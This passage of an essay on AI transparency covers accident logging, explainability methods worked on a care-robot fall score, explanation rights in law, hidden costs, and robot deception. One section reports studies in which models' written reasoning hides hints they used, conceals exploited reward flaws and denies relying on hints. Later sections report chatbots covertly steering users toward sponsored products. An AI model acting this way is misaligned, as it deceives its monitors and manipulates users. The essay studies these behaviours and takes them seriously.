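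OpenAI also controlled access to the evidence. It set the dates in scope, supplied the data and could redact non-public information, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They began with about 285 transcripts and received most of the rest after pointing out that the collection was incomplete. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, would have. *Ethical Governance is essential to building Trust in Robotics and AI Systems* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018) argues that people need to see accident investigations as both impartial and robust. Investigators who depend on a company's goodwill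 for their data will find it hard to be seen as impartial, however careful their work.

### When a log becomes surveillance

A record detailed enough to reconstruct an accident also describes much else that happened in the room. The draft for the ethical black box has fields for sound recordings and camera images. In Rose's case, the recorder had stored the location of everyone in her flat for 24 hours, including a cleaner who had probably never agreed to it. Leaving out sound and images reduces the loss of privacy but doesn't prevent it. A stillness reading every two seconds would show when the care robot's patient slept, woke and got out of bed. A log of calls might also let the hospital time how quickly each nurse responded, which could be useful after an accident but oppressive if done routinely.

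One reply is to restrict who may use the records and for what. In aviation, according to Winfield and colleagues' study of robot accidents, investigators may use the information they collect in major inquiries only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Airlines and hospitals often keep their own safety teams separate from line management so that staff will speak openly. This rule is hard to reconcile with the original purpose of the ethical black box, which Winfield and Jirotka proposed partly as a way to establish accountability and responsibility. If the family could not use the log against the operator, the rule would protect the nurses' privacy partly by sacrificing the patient's interests. A workable rule might let courts and regulators obtain the records of a particular incident while barring managers from browsing the rest.

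The operator can also store less data and delete it sooner. The few numbers in the third log are enough to establish why the robot did not call, without a picture of the patient. The robot could save those numbers only after an impact above a set level, so that it keeps no record of quiet nights. That level must be low enough to catch softer falls, such as the slide from the bed. Deleting data sooner also risks losing evidence, and a short retention period benefits an operator with something to hide as much as it benefits the patient.

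Tamper evidence addresses that risk by making secret changes detectable. The draft for robots specifies a non-cryptographic checksum for each record, which is suited to catching accidental damage, but anyone who alters the record on purpose can calculate a new checksum. A stronger method is to store a cryptographic hash of each entry in the next one. If the operator later changes 0.67 to 0.57, the hash of that entry no longer matches the copy in the next. The operator could still recalculate the whole chain, so it should regularly deposit the latest hash with an outsider, such as a regulator.

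The operator can still erase an old entry from such a chain. If the operator keeps the entry's hash, the rest of the chain can still be verified. A few readings between 0 and 1 are easy to guess and test against a hash, so each entry should also contain a random number that the operator erases with it. The operator could keep a second chain that records everyone who opens the log, including a manager who looks up a nurse's response times. But the method protects only what has already gone into the log, so it would have preserved the false commands in the agents' transcripts as securely as the true ones.

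## Explaining why a particular output was produced

A log can show that the care robot's score was 0.67 and its threshold 0.70, but explainability requires somebody to turn those numbers into an answer the family can understand. Charisi and colleagues suggest giving robots that help people at home a "Why did you do that?" button, which makes the robot explain its last action, perhaps aloud. They think this would be fairly easy to build for a robot with a fixed set of responses and harder for one that learns. This family wants to know why the robot did nothing, so the button would need some adapting.

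Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, distinguishes explaining one decision from explaining a whole system. His example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. Explaining one decision would mean showing how a prisoner's answers to 137 questions produced a risk score of 80%. Explaining the system would mean showing how much the questions about housing count compared with those about family. Someone who can explain the system and has the prisoner's answers can usually explain the decision too. The reverse doesn't hold, because a few extreme answers may account for one prisoner's score even if nobody can describe the rest of the program.

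### Models that people can read

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) contrasts models whose workings a person can follow with *post hoc* explanations, which a separate method produces after the output. A post hoc explanation might be a heat map over an image, a list of similar past cases or a sentence written by a second model. It lets a developer keep an accurate model that people can't follow. Lipton warns that such an explanation can be plausible but wrong, especially if the developer designs it to satisfy users.

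He divides readable models by what a person can follow. In his stricter sense, a model is *simulatable* if someone could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* applies to the training method, for instance whether it is certain to reach a single solution. The care robot's formula is simulatable and decomposable, but algorithmic transparency does not apply because nobody trained it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models under these three headings, but it uses "algorithmic transparency" for a different property, the openness of the calculation from input to output.

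A simple type of model is not always easy to follow. A weighted sum of 3,000 sensor readings would be harder to follow than a small neural network. Weights can also mislead. Lipton notes that a model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use readable models when the stakes are high. She calls it a myth that such models predict less well, at least for data whose inputs are already meaningful. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. She also reports that three rules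 using only age and past crimes were as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. With that many inputs, if clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

This argument is persuasive for a care robot that receives three meaningful readings, but less so for the rival manufacturer's neural network, which learned from recordings. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision. In that field, she claims only that developers can make models readable in some ways without losing accuracy.

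Rudin's other argument concerns *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reports the factors that determined the output. Many post hoc methods fit a simple model to the outputs of a complicated one, and the simple model can match those outputs while using different factors. Rudin would call such models summaries of predictions rather than explanations. Her example is an investigation of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, whose reporters fitted a model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so their model could have fitted well even if COMPAS used only those two. ProPublica also found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants, a finding that does not depend on how the program works inside.

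### Rather than what?

Even a faithful explanation may not answer the question somebody asked. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another and found that why-questions are contrastive: people ask why one thing happened instead of another, which Miller calls the *foil*. In his example, someone asks why a program labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle. It is enough to answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without listing other differences such as its eyes and lack of wings.

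The foil for the missing call depends on who is asking.

| Who asks | What they expected | The difference that answers them |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Any fall brings a nurse | The robot calls only for falls that score 0.70 or more, and a silent fall scores lower |
| Nurse | A fall like this used to bring a call | Version 2.3 raised the threshold from 0.65 |
| Engineer | A slightly harder silent fall, with a score of 0.72, brings a call | The impact reading was 0.8 instead of 0.9 |

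Miller also found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes and usually choose one or two, with predictable biases. They find causes more satisfying than statistics, so telling the family that silent falls often score low would probably help less than telling them that the formula counts a cry for help. An explanation is also part of a conversation, so it has to start from what the other person believes. A printout of the formula would not show the patient which of their beliefs was wrong.

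### Two correct explanations of 0.67

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the system to produce another output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who was denied a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. We can find the counterfactuals for the fall by keeping two readings fixed and solving for the value of the third that raises the score by the required 0.03.

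- **Cry for help:** 0.03 ÷ 0.2 = 0.15, so a reading of 0.15 instead of 0 would have brought a nurse.
- **Stillness:** 0.03 ÷ 0.3 = 0.10, so 1.0 instead of 0.9 would have done so.
- **Impact:** 0.03 ÷ 0.5 = 0.06, so 0.86 instead of 0.8 would have done so.

Wachter and colleagues' ideal counterfactual changes the values as little as possible. The smallest change to a single reading is the one in impact. Spreading the change over all three readings makes it smaller still, since 0.84, 0.92 and 0.02 also give exactly 0.70. Neither counterfactual helps the patient, who has no reason to want a harder fall. The cry requires the largest change, but it is the only one the patient could make next time. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different result in future, and they recommend giving several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what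 the person can change.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people often confuse counterfactual explanations with contrastive ones, which clarify the difference between two outcomes. The two kinds of explanation are distinct when there are several possible outcomes, but the distinction blurs when a system can only call or not call.

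An attribution instead divides the score among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from the output that the model would give on average, then adds the actual readings one at a time and records how much each changes the output. The change can depend on the order, so the method averages over all orders. The contribution of input *i* is

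φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where M is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes *i*, and f(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. Lundberg and Lee show that no other way of adding up contributions has three desirable properties. The contributions must add up to the actual output, a missing input must receive nothing, and an input must not receive less if the model changes so that the input matters more.

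For a weighted sum of independent inputs, the order doesn't matter, and each input contributes its weight times the reading minus its average. Suppose each reading averages 0.5, so the starting score is 0.50.

| Reading | Calculation | Contribution | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) | +0.15 | 0.65 |
| Stillness | 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.5) | +0.12 | 0.77 |
| Cry for help | 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) | −0.10 | 0.67 |

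(Lundberg and Lee's printed rule for linear models starts from the formula's constant term, which is 0 here. The total would then be only 0.17, so this is evidently a slip. Elsewhere they start from the average output.)

Both explanations are correct. The attribution explains why the score was 0.67 instead of the average 0.50, and the counterfactuals show what would have brought a nurse. Confusing the two leads to mistakes. Impact made the largest contribution, but it raised the score, so it does not explain why no nurse was called. Changes other than a cry would also have brought a nurse, even though silence was the only factor that lowered the score.

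The attribution also depends on the starting point, which works like Miller's foil. If we start from readings of 0, the contributions are +0.40, +0.27 and 0, and silence has no effect. Compared with a loud cry, silence contributes −0.20.

The results change again if we explain the decision instead of the score, counting a call as 1 and no call as 0. We set every unknown reading to 0.5. The robot then calls only when we know the impact and the stillness but not the cry (0.40 + 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.77). Averaged over the six possible orders, impact and stillness each contribute +1/6 and the cry contributes −1/3. Silence now has the largest effect because learning of it cancels the call.

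### Whether an understandable explanation must be partly false

Charisi and colleagues doubt that anyone can explain a very complex system both simply and truthfully. Such a system may weigh a million features, but a person can follow only a short explanation, which will include the few most important features and leave out the rest. They compare this to telling children that babies come from a shop. They conclude that any human-friendly explanation of such a system must be "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie". Rudin similarly argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong, because a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself.

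The conclusion doesn't follow, because an explanation can leave things out and still be true. "A cry of 0.15 would have brought a nurse" is exactly true, though it leaves out the weights, the threshold and two of the readings. "The robot ignores silent falls" is equally short but false, since a silent fall with impact and stillness both at 0.9 scores 0.72. The story about the shop is also false. A parent could leave out nearly as much and still tell the truth by saying that babies grow inside their mothers.

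A complex system can have short, true explanations of this kind too. If the rival's engineers add a faint cry to the recording, rerun the network and get a call, the counterfactual is true of that network however many parameters it has. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton for the point that a contrastive question is only about the difference between two cases, so an answer can be complete without listing every cause. Rudin's argument works against a simple model meant to stand in for a complex one on every input, but an explanation of one output does not have to cover every input.

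A true explanation can still mislead, because listeners usually assume that a speaker has left out nothing important. Suppose that the ten most influential of a million features account for only 4% of a score. Calling them "the main reasons" might be literally defensible, but it would mislead the listener, so the explanation should give the 4% figure. Some outputs may have no short list of features that accounts for most of the result, and in those cases Charisi and colleagues are right that a list of the top ten is a poor explanation.

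Rozario and Čevora (2023) write in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* that common attribution methods can disagree about which features mattered most, and even about whether a feature raised or lowered the output. Developers often respond by picking their favourite method. Some of these disagreements may arise only because the methods use different starting points, as with the care robot's silence, but a user who sees one chart cannot tell. Rozario and Čevora, who work for a consultancy and draw partly on its projects, would rather test systems thoroughly, as doctors test drugs that work for unknown reasons. Such testing can show how often a fall detector fails, but it can't explain to a family why it failed on a particular night.

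### Whether written reasoning names what influenced the answer

Monitors check a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour. The model produces this reasoning before its answer, so the reasoning is not post hoc, but it may still be unfaithful. It explains the answer only if it includes what determined that answer.

One way to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer is to introduce a known influence and see whether the reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, compared models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, and others were improper, such as an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. When a model switched to the hinted answer,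 the hint had presumably caused the switch, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

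Those models are now old. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged influential hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates are higher than the earlier ones, but the two sets are not directly comparable because the result depends on how researchers score the text. In a companion paper, Young scored the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning in three ways and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Using a keyword count, *Lie to Me* also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers, which are all that many users read.

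*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. The paper is right that leaving out the hint is not the same as making a false statement. But the hint changed the model's answer, so an explanation that omits it does not answer the contrastive question of why the model chose this answer instead of its earlier one.

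Some models also misreport how they reached an answer. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, Walden (2026) instructed models to comment on any unusual content in the question. The models denied relying on hints even when the instructions allowed them to use hints and the experiment showed that they had.

### Tracing the computation inside the network

Another approach is to look for the cause inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced *circuits* in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Circuits are the chains of internal features through which an input leads to an output. The researchers replaced parts of the network with a substitute whose features are easier to label, and mapped how these features influenced one another. They then suppressed or strengthened features in the original network to check whether its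 output changed as the map predicted.

When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the approximate size of the sum and another worked out that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The explanation was clear and the method valid, but the model hadn't used it. Examining the circuit showed this mismatch without a planted hint, and also showed how the model had reached its answer.

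The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their map describes the substitute model, so Rudin's objection to such models applies to any part of the map that they have not confirmed in the original network. Someone would also have to translate a circuit into an answer a family could use.

### The right to an explanation

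European law gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, though lawyers disputed its existence for years. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it permits them, the person generally has a right to human intervention and a right to contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision itself only in a recital, part of its non-binding introduction. Wachter and colleagues therefore argued in 2017 that the regulation contained no binding right to one.

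The EU Court of Justice took a broader view in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives such a person a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so sending a complex formula or describing every step is not enough. It might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

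It is uncertain whether these rules would help the care robot's patient. No human took part that night, and the missing call could have affected the patient significantly, but a court would first have to accept that failing to call is a "decision". If the court accepted that, the cry reading of 0.15 would be the sort of information the Court described, but the operator's reason for raising the threshold probably would not.

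Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It is broader than the GDPR right because it also covers decisions that people make based on a system's output. But it applies only when the system is used for a high-risk purpose listed in Annex III, with some exceptions, and the decision has significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the right. It would not cover a care robot regulated only as machinery.

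American credit law requires a lender that refuses credit to give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. By that standard, the explanation "the score was 0.67 and the threshold is 0.70" would be inadequate.

### Contesting an output that nobody can explain

A person can sometimes challenge a decision without understanding how the system reached it. Walmsley tentatively proposes *contestability*, the ability to challenge a system's decisions, as a substitute when nobody can explain how the system works. One form is human review, as when a judge treats a COMPAS score as one piece of evidence and hears the defendant's objections. Developers can also ask users during design whether the outputs seem accurate and fair. A system that learns from feedback can treat a challenge as a sign of error, as a music service does when a listener dislikes a song.

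Walmsley acknowledges that review takes time and that reviewers have their own biases. He also notes that a defendant and the state want different things, whereas a listener and a music service both want better recommendations. The care robot involves a similar conflict. If complaints about missed falls lowered the threshold and complaints about false alarms raised it, the threshold would depend on who complained more. Nurses would have a reason to complain after every false alarm, but a patient might never learn that the robot had missed a fall.

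An output is easiest to contest when the mistake is visible from outside the system. The family can show that the patient fell and no nurse came, even if they know nothing about the formula, but someone refused a loan cannot show that they would have repaid it. Walmsley observes that discrimination against one person is harder to prove than a pattern across a group, because someone can usually find a plausible justification for a single decision.

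Even the family would be better off with an explanation. Lipton thinks a useful explanation should make testable claims and come with a way to change the decision if those claims prove false. If the family doesn't know the threshold and its history, the operator can truthfully reply that the robot worked as designed. Knowing that the threshold used to be 0.65 would let the family contest the design.

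## Absence of hidden costs and undisclosed interests

The family's case against the design would be stronger if they also knew why the operator had raised the threshold. Cost transparency is the absence of such hidden interests and of other hidden costs. It concerns the terms on which somebody offers a system and whose interests the system serves, which makes it different in kind from the other five senses, which concern how a system came about, what it does and why.

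Two hospitals could have identical care robots, both set to call a nurse at a score of 0.70. One hospital chose that threshold because a trial had shown that nurses reached real falls sooner when they had fewer false alarms to answer. The other chose it to save money. The two robots would respond to the same falls, pass through the same internal states, write the same logs and give the same explanation of a score of 0.67. The hospitals' different reasons would appear only in the change records, if somebody had written them down, and patients do not normally see those records.

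The second hospital could put up a notice by the bed: "This robot may not call a nurse if you fall silently. We set it this way because false alarms cost us money." That would reveal the hidden interest without mentioning the formula. A patient who read it could decide to shout after a fall, or ask for a nurse to check on them at night.

### Who pays, and in what

The costs of using an AI system come in several currencies, and the user does not always pay them.

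| Cost | Example | What a useful disclosure would include |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A cheap subscription with expensive extras | The total for typical use |
| Personal data | A chatbot that uses old conversations to choose advertisements | Which data, and for what purpose |
| Paid steering | A travel assistant that recommends a flight because the airline pays | Who paid, and what the assistant would otherwise have recommended |
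| Dependence | A ward that stops its night rounds because a robot is watching | What it would take to stop using the system |
| Energy | A data centre that draws on a town's electricity and water | How much it uses, and what the figure leaves out |

Money is the easiest of these to disclose because it has a unit. Dependence is harder, partly because it grows with use. A ward could send the robot back on the first day, but a year later it might have to hire night staff first. Energy differs from the rest because its use can burden people who never use the system, and a notice to users would not reach them.

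With the care robot, the operator saves money while the patient faces a greater risk of lying on the floor unattended. No bill or privacy notice would record that tradeoff.

### Why competition can leave prices hidden

Companies may not warn customers about a rival's hidden charges, even though doing so seems like a way to win those customers. Gabaix and Laibson showed why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). They call a feature of a product *shrouded* if the seller hides it even though revealing it would cost almost nothing. Their examples include bank fees and printer ink. In one survey they cite, only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

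If all buyers reasoned carefully, sellers would gain nothing by hiding a price, since buyers would assume a hidden price was high. The model therefore includes *myopic* buyers, who don't think about extras when they choose a product.

Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Unaware guests spend another $20 after they arrive on extras such as parking and telephone calls, which cost the hotel nothing. Competition drives profits to zero, so if every guest is unaware, the hotel charges $80 for the room and makes up the difference on the extras. A rival called Transparent charges $100, gives the extras away and warns everyone about the first hotel's prices. But a guest who heeds the warning can avoid the extras, for example by bringing a mobile phone, at an inconvenience worth $10. The first hotel then costs that guest $90 in total, which is still less than Transparent's $100. The warning helps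 the guest and hurts the first hotel, but Transparent gains no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the *curse of debiasing*.

If 80% of guests are unaware, the extras bring in an average of $16 per guest, and competition pushes the room price down to $84.

| Share of guests who are unaware | Room price | Unaware guest pays | Aware guest pays, with inconvenience | Can Transparent attract aware guests at $100? |
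|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $100 | $90 (if warned) | No |
| 80% | $84 | $104 | $94 | No |
| 60% | $88 | $108 | $98 | No |
| 40% | $92 | $112 | $102 | Yes |

In general, hidden prices can survive if the share of myopic buyers is greater than *e*/*p*, where *e* is the cost of avoiding the extra and *p* is the highest price the seller can charge for it. Here that is 10/20, or one half. If the share is lower, hotels in the model advertise their extras at $10 and their rooms at $90, so everyone pays $100.

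Hidden costs are safer for the seller when informed buyers can easily avoid them. Chatbots that are paid to steer users may be an example. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Wu and colleagues tested 23 leading models and found that most would recommend a sponsored flight at about twice the price when an operator gently nudged them to. They also tested short prompts that users could add to protect themselves. The most effective one reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero on two OpenAI models. A user who knows this prompt has little reason to leave a free chatbot that steers other people, so a rival without sponsors would gain little by teaching it to users.

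Patients who can shout are in a similar position. If they paid for their own robots, they could buy the cheaper one and shout after a fall. Patients who have lost their voice after a stroke could not protect themselves this way, and a rival could win them as customers by advertising a robot that responds to silent falls.

The model is less convincing where people learn from experience. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they have held an account, though they expect new customers and new fees to keep the practice going. People also need to notice the extra cost to learn from it. A bank fee appears on a statement, but a traveller who books the sponsored flight may never see the cheaper one.

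Gabaix and Laibson are cautious about legal remedies. They write that "nobody yet knows how to compel transparency", and note that a bank charges fees for thousands of services and has no single figure comparable to the cost of ink per page. But they cite an experiment in which business students avoided investment funds with high fees only when the researchers explicitly pointed out the fees. This suggests that how prominently fees are displayed matters at least as much as whether the information is available.

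### Deception about what the machine is

A seller can also hide an interest behind the machine's apparent personality. In 2010 a group convened by two British research councils, the EPSRC and the AHRC, drafted five principles of robotics. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprints them with their commentary. In its semi-legal wording, the fourth principle is that robots should not have a deceptive design that exploits vulnerable users, and that "their machine nature should be transparent". In the wording for a general audience, it is that nobody should use "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit vulnerable users.

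The two versions require different things. A toy that whimpers when its owner puts it away could satisfy the second as long as nobody profits from the whimpering. The first also requires that the owner be able to find out that the toy feels nothing. According to the commentary, owners and other people who deal with a robot should have a way to learn its true nature, and perhaps also its intended purpose.

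The drafters' main example is a robot toy that comforts someone who cannot keep a pet. They welcome this use, but once the owner is attached to the toy, the manufacturer could claim that it has needs or desires that cost the owner or the family more money. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the academics in the group were strikingly unanimous about this danger. They had all seen how readily people misunderstand robots, and thought that this confusion allowed companies and governments to manipulate people. Boden and colleagues report that this principle was the hardest to express. They left open how to put it into practice, but suggested a visible bar code or a public register of what each robot does.

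People can also misunderstand a robot that nobody designed to mislead them. Matthias (2015), in *Robot lies in health care*, starts from the premise that users who know little about robotics naturally credit a machine with more than it can do, especially in the care of elderly people and children. He derives four criteria from an analysis of autonomy, trust and how deception erodes trust. Deception that meets all four is permissible and in some cases morally indicated. The care robot's operator would struggle to defend itself on these grounds, because the patient's false belief made them less able to protect themselves, and its discovery would damage trust in every other machine on the ward.

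Whether the operator deceived the patient depends on the definition. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher says robotic deception requires a signal or representation that creates a false or misleading impression, and he distinguishes three kinds. In *external state deception*, a robot misrepresents something in the world. In *superficial state deception*, it appears to have a capacity or feeling that it lacks. In *hidden state deception*, it conceals a capacity that it has, like a robot whose eyes turn away while a hidden camera keeps recording. Danaher considers the last kind the most worrying and calls it a form of betrayal, but he thinks simulating feelings is usually not deception. He also builds on an account by Isaac and Bridewell, in which a misleading statement is deceptive only if it serves an ulterior end, and notes that this end often belongs to the designer or manufacturer. The operator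 of the care robot did have an ulterior end, but the robot gave no false signal, so by Danaher's definition deception probably didn't cause the patient's mistake.

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked 498 people recruited online to judge Danaher's three kinds of deception. Each participant read one story. In the first, a robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, that her husband will be home soon, although he died three years ago. In the second, a robot cleaning a holiday rental secretly films a guest. In the third, a robot helping a shop worker carry a couch says it will be sore tomorrow.

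| | Lie about the husband | Secret filming | Pretended soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval (−100 to 100) | 22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Called it deceptive | 93 of 169 | 117 of 161 | 92 of 166 |
| Said it could not be justified | 10 | 58 | 38 |

(The group sizes add up to 496, two fewer than the stated total.) Participants found the lie and the pretended soreness about equally deceptive, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the pretence. Deceptiveness alone therefore does not explain their judgements. The researchers had expected more people to be unsure whether pretended feelings were deceptive, since ethicists disagree on the question, but "not sure" answers were about equally common for all three stories.

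The stories differ in more than the kind of deception. The lie was meant to spare Maria pain, whereas nobody told the guest what the filming was for. Approval would probably have fallen sharply if the robot had told Maria the same kind of lie to sell her something. The results may therefore reflect whose interests a deception serves as much as they reflect Danaher's categories. Participants seem to have looked for those interests. In the filming story, 111 of the 161 said that the property's owner or manager had also been deceptive. The press summary *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) says that most participants thought the filming unjustifiable, but the count was 58 of 161 (36%).

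People may react differently to a real robot than to a story. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* describes a field study in which older adults used a robot that showed emotions with deliberate restraint. When interviewers asked whether the robot was emotionally deceptive, 21% said yes, and all of them scored medium or high on attachment to it. Recognising the illusion had evidently not prevented their attachment, and the fourth principle's drafters feared that a manufacturer could exploit such attachment.

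### Advertisements in chatbots

Paid influence became a practical question for chatbot users in 2026. On 16 January, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would test advertisements, and it brought Go, its $8-a-month subscription, to the United States. The test began there on 9 February. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), logged-in adults on the free and Go tiers see ads, while more expensive subscriptions have none. By August the company had extended the ads to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is taking ads into image generation* reports that they have also run in 31 European countries since late August.

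OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and are "always clearly labeled as sponsored" and visually separate from the answer. Engadget's *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT* describes the ads as a section beneath the answer with the sponsor's name, logo and a link. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads To Compete With Google Maps* (2026) reports that the label changed from "Sponsored" to "Ad" in June.

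Under this arrangement, users give up data as well as attention. OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. Users can switch off personalisation, and free users can refuse ads altogether in exchange for fewer free messages a day. The company is fairly transparent about what users give up, because it discloses the terms and offers an alternative.

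But the terms can change quickly, so users have to reread them to stay informed. In February OpenAI said that ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported that by August the company was allowing some health and finance ads, and that the rules had changed four times since March. Engadget reported in October that users would still not see ads while discussing their personal health.

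Users also have difficulty checking the promise that answers are independent. A label identifies the ad but does not show what the answer would have been without advertisers. OpenAI has arranged for two outside firms, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, to examine its ads. According to Digital Trends, their task is to check how OpenAI applies its brand-safety rules, in a controlled setting without real conversations. This tests where ads appear and would not detect bias in the answers.

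Other companies may not keep ads and answers apart. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) studies *generated native advertising*, in which a language model blends an ad into the text of its answer. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about ads in chatbot answers, notes that such an ad may read more smoothly without a label and feel intrusive with one. This gives sellers a reason to leave the ads unlabelled.

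Labels may not protect people from hidden promotion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. With traditional search placement, 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book, close to the 20% expected if promotion made no difference. With a chatbot instructed to persuade them, 61.2% did. Adding a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent, participants detected the promotion less than 10% of the time.

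These experiments don't show that ChatGPT's ads work the same way, because the chatbot in the experiments argued for a product, while ChatGPT's ads appear in a box beneath the answer. Participants also had little at stake in choosing a book, and people might be more careful with a mortgage. But the experiments are good evidence that a label designed for a list of search results may not be enough in a conversation.

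In August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because it had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. By January OpenAI must publish an archive covering a year of ads, including their advertisers, dates, targeting and reach. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI integrates advertisements into ChatGPT’s image generation feature* adds that ChatGPT may be exempt from some limits on targeting people by sensitive personal data because it is classified as a search engine rather than a platform. Few users will read the archive, but researchers and journalists could use it to find patterns that no single user would notice.

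### Prices, machine identity and energy

Some laws require sellers to disclose that an algorithm has personalised a price. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires many businesses to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." EU consumer law requires online traders to tell buyers when they have personalised a price by automated means. Neither law requires the seller to say whether the price is higher or lower than other people's, so the disclosure doesn't tell buyers what personalisation costs them.

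Article 50 of the AI Act covers a different kind of concealment, hiding the use of AI itself. Providers of systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Other exceptions apply, including for some law enforcement uses.

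Like the fourth robotics principle, these duties require honesty about what the machine is. They do not require disclosure of what somebody made it to do, which the principle's drafters thought people should perhaps also be able to learn. The care robot's patient already knew that it was a machine, so would have learned nothing new from the required disclosure. A chatbot that introduced itself as AI and then recommended its owner's products could comply with Article 50, though it might break consumer law on hidden advertising.

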